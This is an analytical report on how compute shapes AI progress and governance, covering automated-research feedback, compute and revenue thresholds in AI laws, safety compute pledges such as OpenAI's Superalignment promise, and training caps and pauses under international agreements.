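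They estimate the actual figure has been about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

The conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold progress a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But they think the reported fourfold gain is too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would amount to only about 4% a point.

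Growth in research spending has to be adjusted for the prices of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits the purpose, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Suppose spending triples in a year, half of it goes on compute, wages are flat, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute by the end of the year. Research inputs then grow 3.7-fold, the return to research is 0.85 instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 15% to 18%. An analyst who used unadjusted spending would think self-sustaining acceleration was closer than it is.

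The test describes the present, and the feedback could weaken later if experiments become the bottleneck. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. That evidence comes from one agent run on one task. The calculation also omits revenue from better models, which could strengthen the feedback by paying for more chips.

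*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways AI can contribute to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Both must improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of automated labour has to cover more tasks.

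For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, which has to be above 1:

- **Efficiency: 1.07.** The work done per unit of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms.
- **Capability: 3.45.** This combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Only 46% of the horizon's growth counts, because the rest came from more training compute.

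Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence.

The model also contains a σ, but this one measures how readily automated labour replaces human labour across research tasks, which is not what Whitfill and Wu estimated. No direct estimate of it exists, and Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation. The value matters little here because the capability return would be about 1.35 even with σ at zero, and the efficiency return doesn't depend on σ.

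A larger problem for judging compute bottlenecks is that Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges. Past efficiency gains came from more experiments as well as more staff, so dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone attributes to staff some gains that came from experiments. Using an appendix's growth rate for research inputs, which includes experimental compute, lowers the efficiency return to 0.80.

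Even that rate is based on growth in compute spending, which is 3.7-fold a year. If a dollar also bought 1.49 times as much compute each year, the return would be about 0.65. An explosion therefore looks borderline when staff are the only input counted, and unlikely when experiments are counted too. But Tadepalli also leaves out fully automated research and AI systems that choose research directions better than any person, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

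### What spending on coding agents measures

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, valued at API prices, which are what OpenAI charges outside developers for tokens. Epoch fitted separate growth rates to different parts of the series, so this rate describes only the most recent part. If use doubled every month for a year, it would grow about 4,100-fold.

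OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at those prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Willison (2026) says the line in OpenAI's chart is almost flat at $150 to $165 from June into July, then rises steeply to about $600. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

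The series multiplies tokens by their list price, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models, so the figure overstates the cost of the compute. Anthropic took in nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers in early 2026. At that ratio, $600 of tokens would cost about $90 in compute. Switching to a model with a higher price per token would also raise the total, even if researchers used no more tokens.

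The bill can also depend heavily on how people run their agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a month in which about 100 agents cost $1.3 million, or $300,000 if optimised. That difference is as large as two months of growth in the OpenAI series.

Higher prices don't explain all of the growth. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* counts tokens instead of dollars, and median token use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. But the compute used per token also varies between models.

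A more direct measure is the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to running coding agents internally. According to a July 2026 statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, this share grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. As it grows, it leaves a smaller share for experiments, so the rise in agent use could itself make compute a greater constraint on research.

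None of these series measures how much research was produced. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't be as fast as the growth in these series, and that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

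OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, but even if an agent-workday were as productive as a human one, total labour would be only about four times what the humans supply. With compute fixed, four times the labour would raise research effort 2.3-fold if σ is 2 and 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5, which would be hard to tell apart in a laboratory that is also adding chips. With a hundred times the labour, the increases would be 30-fold and 2-fold, but if σ were high, the acceleration would already be under way by the time the difference was obvious.

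## Writing legal thresholds in operations, cost or revenue

Lawmakers have to decide which developers to regulate before anyone knows how far automated research will speed up AI. They usually do it with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a simple rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts extra duties on whoever exceeds it. In AI law the quantity has usually been training compute, and the limit is then called a compute threshold. Some bills also used the cost of training, and the newest laws add the company's revenue. Because compute keeps getting cheaper, a compute limit and a training-cost limit that cover the same developers today will cover different ones in a few years.

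### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Limits | How the tests combine | Inflation adjustment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | "Or": the regulator can also use other criteria | Not applicable | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Operations only | Not applicable | Revoked, January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations; $100 million in compute costs | "And" | Yes | Vetoed, September 2024 |
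| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue | "And", for the heavier duties | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, the regulator may consider other measures, such as the number of parameters, the estimated cost of training, test results, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold.

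President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill would have raised the dollar threshold each year in line with consumer prices.

California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar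 year. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York started with cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the law originally covered models above both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. (The $5 million figure mattered for cheaper models distilled from a frontier model.)

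An amendment replaced these tests with California's. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report safety incidents, but only large developers, meaning those that also meet the revenue test, face civil penalties for failing to do so.

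Illinois adopted the same two limits in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's law the first to require independent safety audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

### Five years of cheaper compute

The performance that a nominal dollar of chips buys has grown about 45% a year. If that continues, a fixed sum will buy about 6.4 times as much compute after five years, and a training run that cost $100 million will cost about $16 million. If the sum is also adjusted for inflation, as SB 1047 would have required, the compute it buys will grow faster, by 49% a year, reaching 7.3 times as much after five years.

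SB 1047's two limits started close together. If chips last two years and run at 35% of their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations used up about $120 million of H100s at 2025 prices. Any developer above the operations limit was therefore above the cost limit too. After about six months of falling prices, the same run would cost less than $100 million, and the cost limit would begin to exempt developers. (At a cloud rent of $2 per chip-hour, this would take about 15 months.)

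By 2030, 10²⁶ operations would cost $19 million, and $100 million would buy 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A joint test requires a developer to exceed both limits, so only the higher one matters. SB 1047 would in effect have become a compute threshold that rose every year without a vote.

The table applies these prices to four invented developers in 2030.

| Developer | Training run | Cost of run | Yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations? | Over $100 million? | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue? |
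|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $37 million | $50 million | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10²⁷ | $370 million | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Established software company | 2 × 10²⁶ | $37 million | $5 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maker of an efficient model | 5 × 10²⁵ | $9 million | $2 billion | No | No | No |

In 2025 the start-up's run would have cost about $240 million, so it would have met the cost test. A limit in operations covers more developers over time, because more of them can afford a run of that size. A limit in dollars stops covering some developers even though they train models as large as those it used to cover. Neither limit is likely to stop covering the leading developers soon, since the cost of the largest runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. The EU's limit would cover all four developers in the table.

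The revenue limit doesn't depend on the price of compute. With inflation of 3% a year, $500 million in 2030 would be worth about $430 million in 2025 money, so the limit would cover slightly smaller companies. But a company has the heavier duties only if it exceeds both the revenue limit and the operations limit, so the laboratory with no product escapes them even though it trains the largest model in the table. New York's original cost test would have covered that laboratory and left out the software company, while the amended law does the reverse.

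### Compute as a legal measure

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible measures by how early someone can determine them, how easily, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on all three. A developer estimates it before training to set a budget, so it knows in advance which duties will apply. It can calculate compute using fairly standard methods, and the companies that run data centres can check its claim.

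For example, Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours to train. To stay below 10²⁶ operations, the chips would have had to run at under 12% of their 16-bit peak, which is implausibly slow for a large run. Anyone who knew the chip-hours could therefore conclude that the model exceeded the threshold.

Models near the limit are harder to classify. A run of 80 million H100-hours comes to 10²⁶ operations at 35% utilisation but only 7 × 10²⁵ at 25%. If the developer owns its data centre, there may be no outside company to ask. This matters because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may mostly decide that it doesn't, as Bommasani and colleagues warn based on an earlier New York AI law.

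The main objection to thresholds in operations is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls 3-fold each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁵ about two years later. If it falls 16-fold each year, the developer can do so after ten months. The later model could be just as dangerous yet fall outside every American rule in the first table.

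Lawmakers could change the number, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ after five years to keep marking a fixed level of ability, assuming the 3-fold yearly saving. A run of that size would then cost about $76,000, so the law would cover many small companies and university groups. If the limit is meant to keep marking the largest runs, which have grown 5-fold a year, it would have to rise to about 3 × 10²⁹ over the same period.

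SB 53 mostly takes the second approach. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, so that the definition of a frontier model keeps applying to models at the frontier. But the legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. That seems right, because an updated limit can keep covering the leading developers' new models but gives no protection once others can cheaply copy what those developers did.

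A second objection is that compute used after pretraining can also make a model more capable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that rules tied to pretraining miss both reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and "test-time compute", the compute used to run a model.

The three state laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, but not inference. As Ord's figures showed, GPT-5 can handle longer tasks when users spend more on each attempt, but its training compute stays the same, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't reflect the difference. If developers get more of their gains this way, the strongest system may no longer be the one with the largest training run.

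Adding inference to the count would be difficult. Total inference mostly reflects how many customers a model has, so a popular but weak model could exceed the limit while a powerful model with few users stayed below it. The compute allowed for a single task would be a better measure, but a user can raise it long after the developer has finished testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that rules will eventually need to define when a change to a product that relies heavily on test-time compute is large enough to require a new assessment.

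Distillation creates a similar gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10²⁵. The smaller model gets much of its ability from the first run, but its own training uses less compute than the limit. Regulators would have to decide how much of the first run to count, and whether to count the compute that produced the answers.

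Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. Training AlphaFold, for example, took only about a millionth of the compute specified in the American limit. Training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't use training compute alone. They think it may work best as an easy first filter for picking out developers to examine more closely. They still consider it perhaps the most attractive measure of the resources behind a model, because alternatives such as monetary cost are hard to calibrate across developers. They also want regulators to be able to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as update its value.

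### Development cost and revenue

A cost limit spares developers who can't afford to comply, and it would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. But the cost of a run depends on what is counted. GPT-4's final run cost between $40 million and $800 million, so a $100 million limit would have covered it under some definitions of cost but not others.

Developers also pay different prices. If a law set its threshold in actual spending, Google, which gets its own chips at cost, could train a larger model before reaching it. A laboratory restricted to H20s would reach the threshold with a smaller model than a laboratory that could buy H100s.

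SB 1047 would have valued every developer's compute at average cloud prices, so the same amount of compute would have counted as the same cost for everyone. But the cost test would then not have measured what developers actually paid. It would have been a second compute threshold that depended on cloud rental prices. If a shortage had doubled those prices, half as much compute would have met the threshold.

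Revenue is easier to check because it appears in a company's accounts, and it gives some idea of whether the company can pay for audits. But Bommasani and colleagues thought general measures of company size were mostly a poor choice for AI. They cited DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They also warned that such measures could cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

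SB 53, enacted three months after their report, solves only one of these problems. A large retailer that trains no frontier model is not covered, because the revenue test applies only to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations. A small developer with a dangerous model is still exempt from the heavier duties, and from the whole law if it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been below even the EU's limit.

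The revenue test also takes effect with a delay. Suppose a frontier developer's revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $1.2 billion in 2027. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company doesn't count as a large developer until January 2028. AI revenue has grown so fast that a company could make several important releases during the delay.

### Regulating companies by their research

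In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed choosing which companies to regulate based on how much they spend on AI research and development, instead of testing each model against a limit.

Research spending includes much that a compute threshold leaves out, such as experiments, failed runs and post-training. A company couldn't avoid a threshold on research spending by training several medium-sized models instead of one large one, or by moving its budget from pretraining to later stages. An established company in another industry also wouldn't come under the rules merely because it was large, which answers one of the objections to a revenue threshold.

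Such a rule, with an illustrative limit of $500 million a year in research compute, would cover Anthropic, which spent about $4.1 billion in 2025. It would not cover Z.ai or MiniMax, which spent at yearly rates of about $370 million and $190 million. DeepSeek may be the hardest case, because the research compute behind V3 may have cost only $24 million to $56 million. A limit low enough to include that spending would also cover many other companies.

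A limit on research spending would also allow more compute as compute got cheaper. If it included wages, which don't fall with chip prices, this would happen more slowly than with a limit on training cost. Regulators would need a rule for dividing the cost of shared pools of chips, like Anthropic's, between research and serving customers. A company near the limit could get below it by classifying more of its compute as serving customers. Research spending is probably a better guide than revenue to which companies will build the strongest systems, but it is harder to audit.

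Brundage and colleagues also focus on companies, but at the audit stage. They want auditors to examine a company's models, hardware and management together, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. However, they use performance to choose which developers need an audit. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

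A performance test avoids the problems caused by falling compute prices and better algorithms. It would cover the maker of an efficient model in the table if the model scored well enough. But the developer couldn't be sure of the result before training, and a rival's release could change it. Brundage and colleagues accept that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also note that a slowdown in benchmark scores could leave very few systems in scope, and that general benchmarks can miss a specialised system with one dangerous ability. For specialised systems, they suggest setting several limits, any one of which would trigger an audit.

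How accurate a threshold has to be depends on what it triggers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register a model. They accept that compute and cost are poor measures of risk. But if a registration rule covers too many companies, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns much more about who is building large models. A ban on releasing a model would need a far better measure.

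This argument supports lighter duties for every developer above 10²⁶ operations and heavier ones for a smaller group, as in the three states. But revenue alone is a poor way to choose the smaller group, because a laboratory that can spend $370 million on a training run can also pay for an audit. The states could include such a laboratory by applying the heavier duties to frontier developers that have either $500 million in revenue or a training run costing more than $100 million at market prices. The maker of the efficient model would still be outside the law unless the states lowered the compute limit or added a test of what a model can do.

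## Stating safety budgets and limits on development

A legal threshold determines which developers have duties. Developers also promise resources for safety research, and governments may one day agree to limit AI development. Both kinds of commitment must be stated in a unit such as compute or money, and a promise that looks generous when a company makes it can become tiny within a few years.

### Four ways to promise 20%

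A developer can promise its safety researchers a fixed amount of compute, a share of its compute, a sum of money or a share of its budget. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on 100,000 H100-equivalents and another $2 billion on everything else, including staff. It sets aside $400 million a year for safety, enough for 20% of its compute. Its compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. Each year a dollar buys 1.45 times as much compute, and the developer's other costs double. The table shows what each promise is worth after three years if the safety researchers spend all of it on compute.

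| Promise | Yearly cost | H100-equivalents | Share of the developer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100-equivalents | $130 million | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| $400 million a year | $400 million | 61,000 | 1% |
| 10% of the total budget | $5.8 billion | 880,000 | 14% |
| 20% of compute | $8.4 billion | 1.28 million | 20% |

All four safety budgets cost the same at the start. The fixed amount of compute ends up smallest because the developer keeps the savings from cheaper chips, while with a fixed sum of money the safety researchers can use those savings to buy more compute. The share of the total budget falls behind the share of compute because the developer spends a larger fraction of its budget on compute each year.

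### OpenAI's pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The words "to date" made this a fixed amount. If the company's stock of compute grows 2.2-fold a year, that amount is about 2% of the stock after three years.

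That rate is Edelman and Ho's figure for the dollar value of OpenAI's compute. If computing power grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the 20% shrinks to 1.25% after two years and 0.3% after three.

The pledge was also vague about timing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The first reading gives four times as much compute as the second. But with fourfold yearly growth, even the first comes to only about 1% of all the compute OpenAI would use over the four years. The word "secured" is unclear too, because OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware and could have counted capacity that was under contract but not yet delivered.

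Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received an ordinary allocation that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 that month. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

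Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the shortage began, but Leike's statement supports their main claim. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, so some of the compute could have gone to those teams, and if the pledge left most of the compute for the fourth year, OpenAI had to provide little in the first. OpenAI stated no baseline or schedule, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the pledge.

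A growing company also has a financial reason to prefer a fixed amount. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and its revenue from $2 billion to over $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years, and OpenAI's finance chief believes more compute would have brought faster growth. At that ratio, 20% of the 2025 capacity corresponds to about $4 billion of yearly revenue, and 20% of the 2023 capacity to $0.4 billion. (The real loss would be smaller if the compute came from research instead of customers.)

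### A third of the research budget

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this amount would grow with the company. Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. A third of that is 22% of all its compute spending, or about $2 billion in six months, excluding staff costs.

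A safety target set as a share of budget lets managers choose between hiring people and buying chips, but it also lets them overstate safety spending. They could count a lot of ordinary product work as "ethical use". A company could also charge its safety team market rent for chips that cost it half as much, and so meet the target with half the compute the money would buy at cost.

Money is the wrong measure when researchers can't buy what they need. An academic with a $10 million grant could rent about 570 H100s for a year at $2 an hour, but no amount of money would buy access to the inner workings of a model that its developer keeps private. The Superalignment team had a similar problem inside OpenAI, where getting chips depended on managers' approval. A promise of model access for the academic, or of chip-hours for the team, would be more useful than a promise of dollars.

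Compute is the wrong measure of a safety budget when skilled people are scarce. OpenAI probably had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, judging by its later total and growth rate. A fifth of those, or 20,000 chips, would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each, while 25 researchers at $330,000 each cost about $8 million. The team would have had 800 chips per person and might have struggled to use them well. Leike's complaint shows that the team needed more compute than it got, but not that it needed 20,000 chips. A company could keep a promise of compute and still do little safety research because it had hired too few people.

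### Taking the compute from customers or from research

Extra chips for safety must come from other uses. Gan's working paper models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating research engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe from then on, and a regulator wants the largest reduction in risk for a given loss of service to customers.

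Taking compute for safety from customers doesn't change when stronger models arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. The delay leaves more time for safety research, but it also prolongs exposure to each risky model along the way. Customers lose from the delay too, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research finishes.

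Gan's main result is that the best source of compute for extra safety work depends on how much of the compute released by finishing early customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If they would end up with less, they benefit less from finishing early, and some of it should also come from capability research.

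In the baseline, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had in the period, mostly early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. But if customers give up 34.5% of their services, the threshold rises above 100%, so capability research should be cut too, whatever happens afterwards.

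The starting split of compute also matters. When capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it releases. Gan applies this to a frontier developer whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That 73% includes safety work and the staff's own use of the models, so capability research's share could be below 64%. The model takes its catastrophe probabilities from a scenario, so it is a better guide to which source to use than to how much risk would be removed.

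The model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the formula:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

In the model, half of the baseline learning needs no compute of its own, and quadrupling safety's share of compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Total compute doubles every six months, so a fixed number of safety chips would fall from 5% of the total to 0.6% over 18 months, and learning would slow by a third. If learning depended on the amount of safety compute instead of its share, the same chips would keep learning at its original speed, and a constant 5% share would nearly double that speed over the same period.

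A safety budget is better stated as a share of compute if researchers have to test safety methods on the largest models, because their experiments then grow with the models. If small models are enough, an absolute amount is better. Gan assumes these values rather than estimating them from data. His advice to spend early depends partly on the share assumption, since 5% of compute takes far fewer chips from customers at the start than at the end.

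### When compute gets cheaper for developers in a race

Even a constant share may be too little if stronger systems are harder to make safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build a powerful system and divide the compute they buy between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

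Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance, respectively, respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, odds of 4 to 1 in favor of avoiding disaster fall to 2.8 to 1, which lowers the probability from 80% to 74%. If θ is 0.5 instead, the probability rises from 80% to 83%. Jensen and colleagues solved the full race numerically and found that, among identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α ÷ β.

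If θ is 2, a developer that quadruples its performance compute needs 16 times as much safety compute to keep the same odds. If it had promised to devote a fixed share of its compute to safety, keeping that promise would require only four times as much.

Subsidising one developer can help or harm safety. A small subsidy may reduce safety by encouraging everyone to race harder, while a very large one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. Subsidising a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often makes things worse. A government would therefore have to judge both the developer's caution and its lead before knowing whether subsidising its compute would help.

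Restricting a compute subsidy to safety work doesn't guarantee that safety work increases. If a developer already uses 1,000 chips for safety and receives 1,000 more for safety, it can move its own chips to improving performance and leave its safety work unchanged. To prevent this, the developer would have to promise a total amount of compute for safety as a condition of the subsidy.

Nobody has measured θ, and Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Compute is the only input in their model, partly because developers can adjust their chip purchases more easily than their hiring of researchers when prices change. If safety depends more on skilled people than performance does, performance will improve faster than safety when chip prices fall, which could make cheap compute more dangerous than the model implies.

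### A cap in operations or in dollars

Governments could also limit development by capping the size of a training run. One of the largest runs of mid-2025 cost about $500 million and used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much the effective compute of the largest permitted run would grow under a cap at either figure, if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year and a dollar buys 1.45 times as much compute each year. Without a cap, physical compute grows 5-fold a year.

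| Cap set in mid-2025 | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3× | 27× | 240× |
| $500 million | 4.4× | 82× | 1,600× |
| None | 15× | 3,400× | 760,000× |

After five years, a cap in dollars allows about six times as much computation as a cap in operations. Like a legal threshold, either cap would have to fall to keep matching the same level of ability. The operations cap would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the dollar cap to about $320,000. Roughly 450 H100s could do a training run of that size in three months, so inspectors would have to look for clusters far smaller than today's largest data centres. The caps could fall more slowly if a lack of large experiments slowed algorithmic progress.

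*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes international institutions that would control access to advanced chips. This approach works best while dangerous systems need huge, visible data centres, and Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think the limits they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient today, but that better development methods could make them less effective.

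*AI breakout time* argues that limits should be based on how long a skilled team would need to reach the forbidden ability (the "breakout time"), rather than on the chips one organisation holds or the compute in one run. Breakout time is closer to what a government wants to know, but any estimate of it depends on how many chips the team could get and how good its algorithms are.

### What a pause would leave unused

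A common objection to a pause is that it would create a compute overhang, meaning available compute that could quickly produce a much stronger system but has not been used to do so. When the pause ended, developers could make several years of progress at once.

Andy Jones made an early version of the overhang argument in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, and he argued that the largest technology companies could already afford a run a hundred times bigger and might do one within months. The overhang he described was money that these companies had but hadn't yet decided to spend.

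The jump took longer than he feared. GPT-4, which by Belfield's figure used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, came out nearly three years later. Renting the compute for its final training run would have cost about $80 million, 16 times as much as for GPT-3's. A developer that could afford such a large run still had to get the chips, connect them and learn how to train at that scale.

The same distinction applies to a pause. Suppose a pause lasts three years, while companies keep buying chips to serve customers and budgets keep growing on trend. The first run afterwards could use 125 times as much compute as the largest run before the pause. That is no more than developers would have used by then without a pause, but they would make the increase in one step.

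If companies stop adding chips and save the money instead, they will need about $21 billion for the same run at the new prices, and a data centre of that size takes two to three years to build. If nobody will spend more than $500 million on a run, cheaper chips alone allow a run only three times as large. The objection is therefore much stronger when companies have already installed the chips than when they have only saved the money. A pause might also reduce demand for new chips, though companies would still want them to run existing models.

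One reply is that developers would catch up quickly, but that this may not always be bad. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper in Gan's series, counts the danger of each month spent with a risky model. A pause adds months at one level of ability, but the extra compute lets the developer pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts before month 12.8 can therefore lower total risk, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. A later pause raises risk because the model developers hold during it is already more dangerous.

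That result assumes that going twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. If the danger rises more steeply with speed, catching up quickly could add risk, which is the worry behind the objection. The paper notes that the AI Futures Project expects very fast progress after an international agreement ends, using compute left unused under the agreement.

The terms of the restart could limit the jump. An agreement could let the largest run grow at most fivefold a year from its size before the pause, however many chips developers had by then. Inspectors would have to stay after the pause ended. A limit set in dollars would weaken each year as chips improved. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear under which conditions such limits should be relaxed.

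### Growing compute during an agreement

Unused compute could also undermine a pause before it ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that stop capability research while continuing safety research. If the country that is behind secretly resumes capability research on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It takes longer than six months because most of its progress came from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

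Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7, although the gap in ability has not changed. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and the countries have to pay for more monitoring. Halving that time doubles the monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive.

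Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit when the response time falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
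| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

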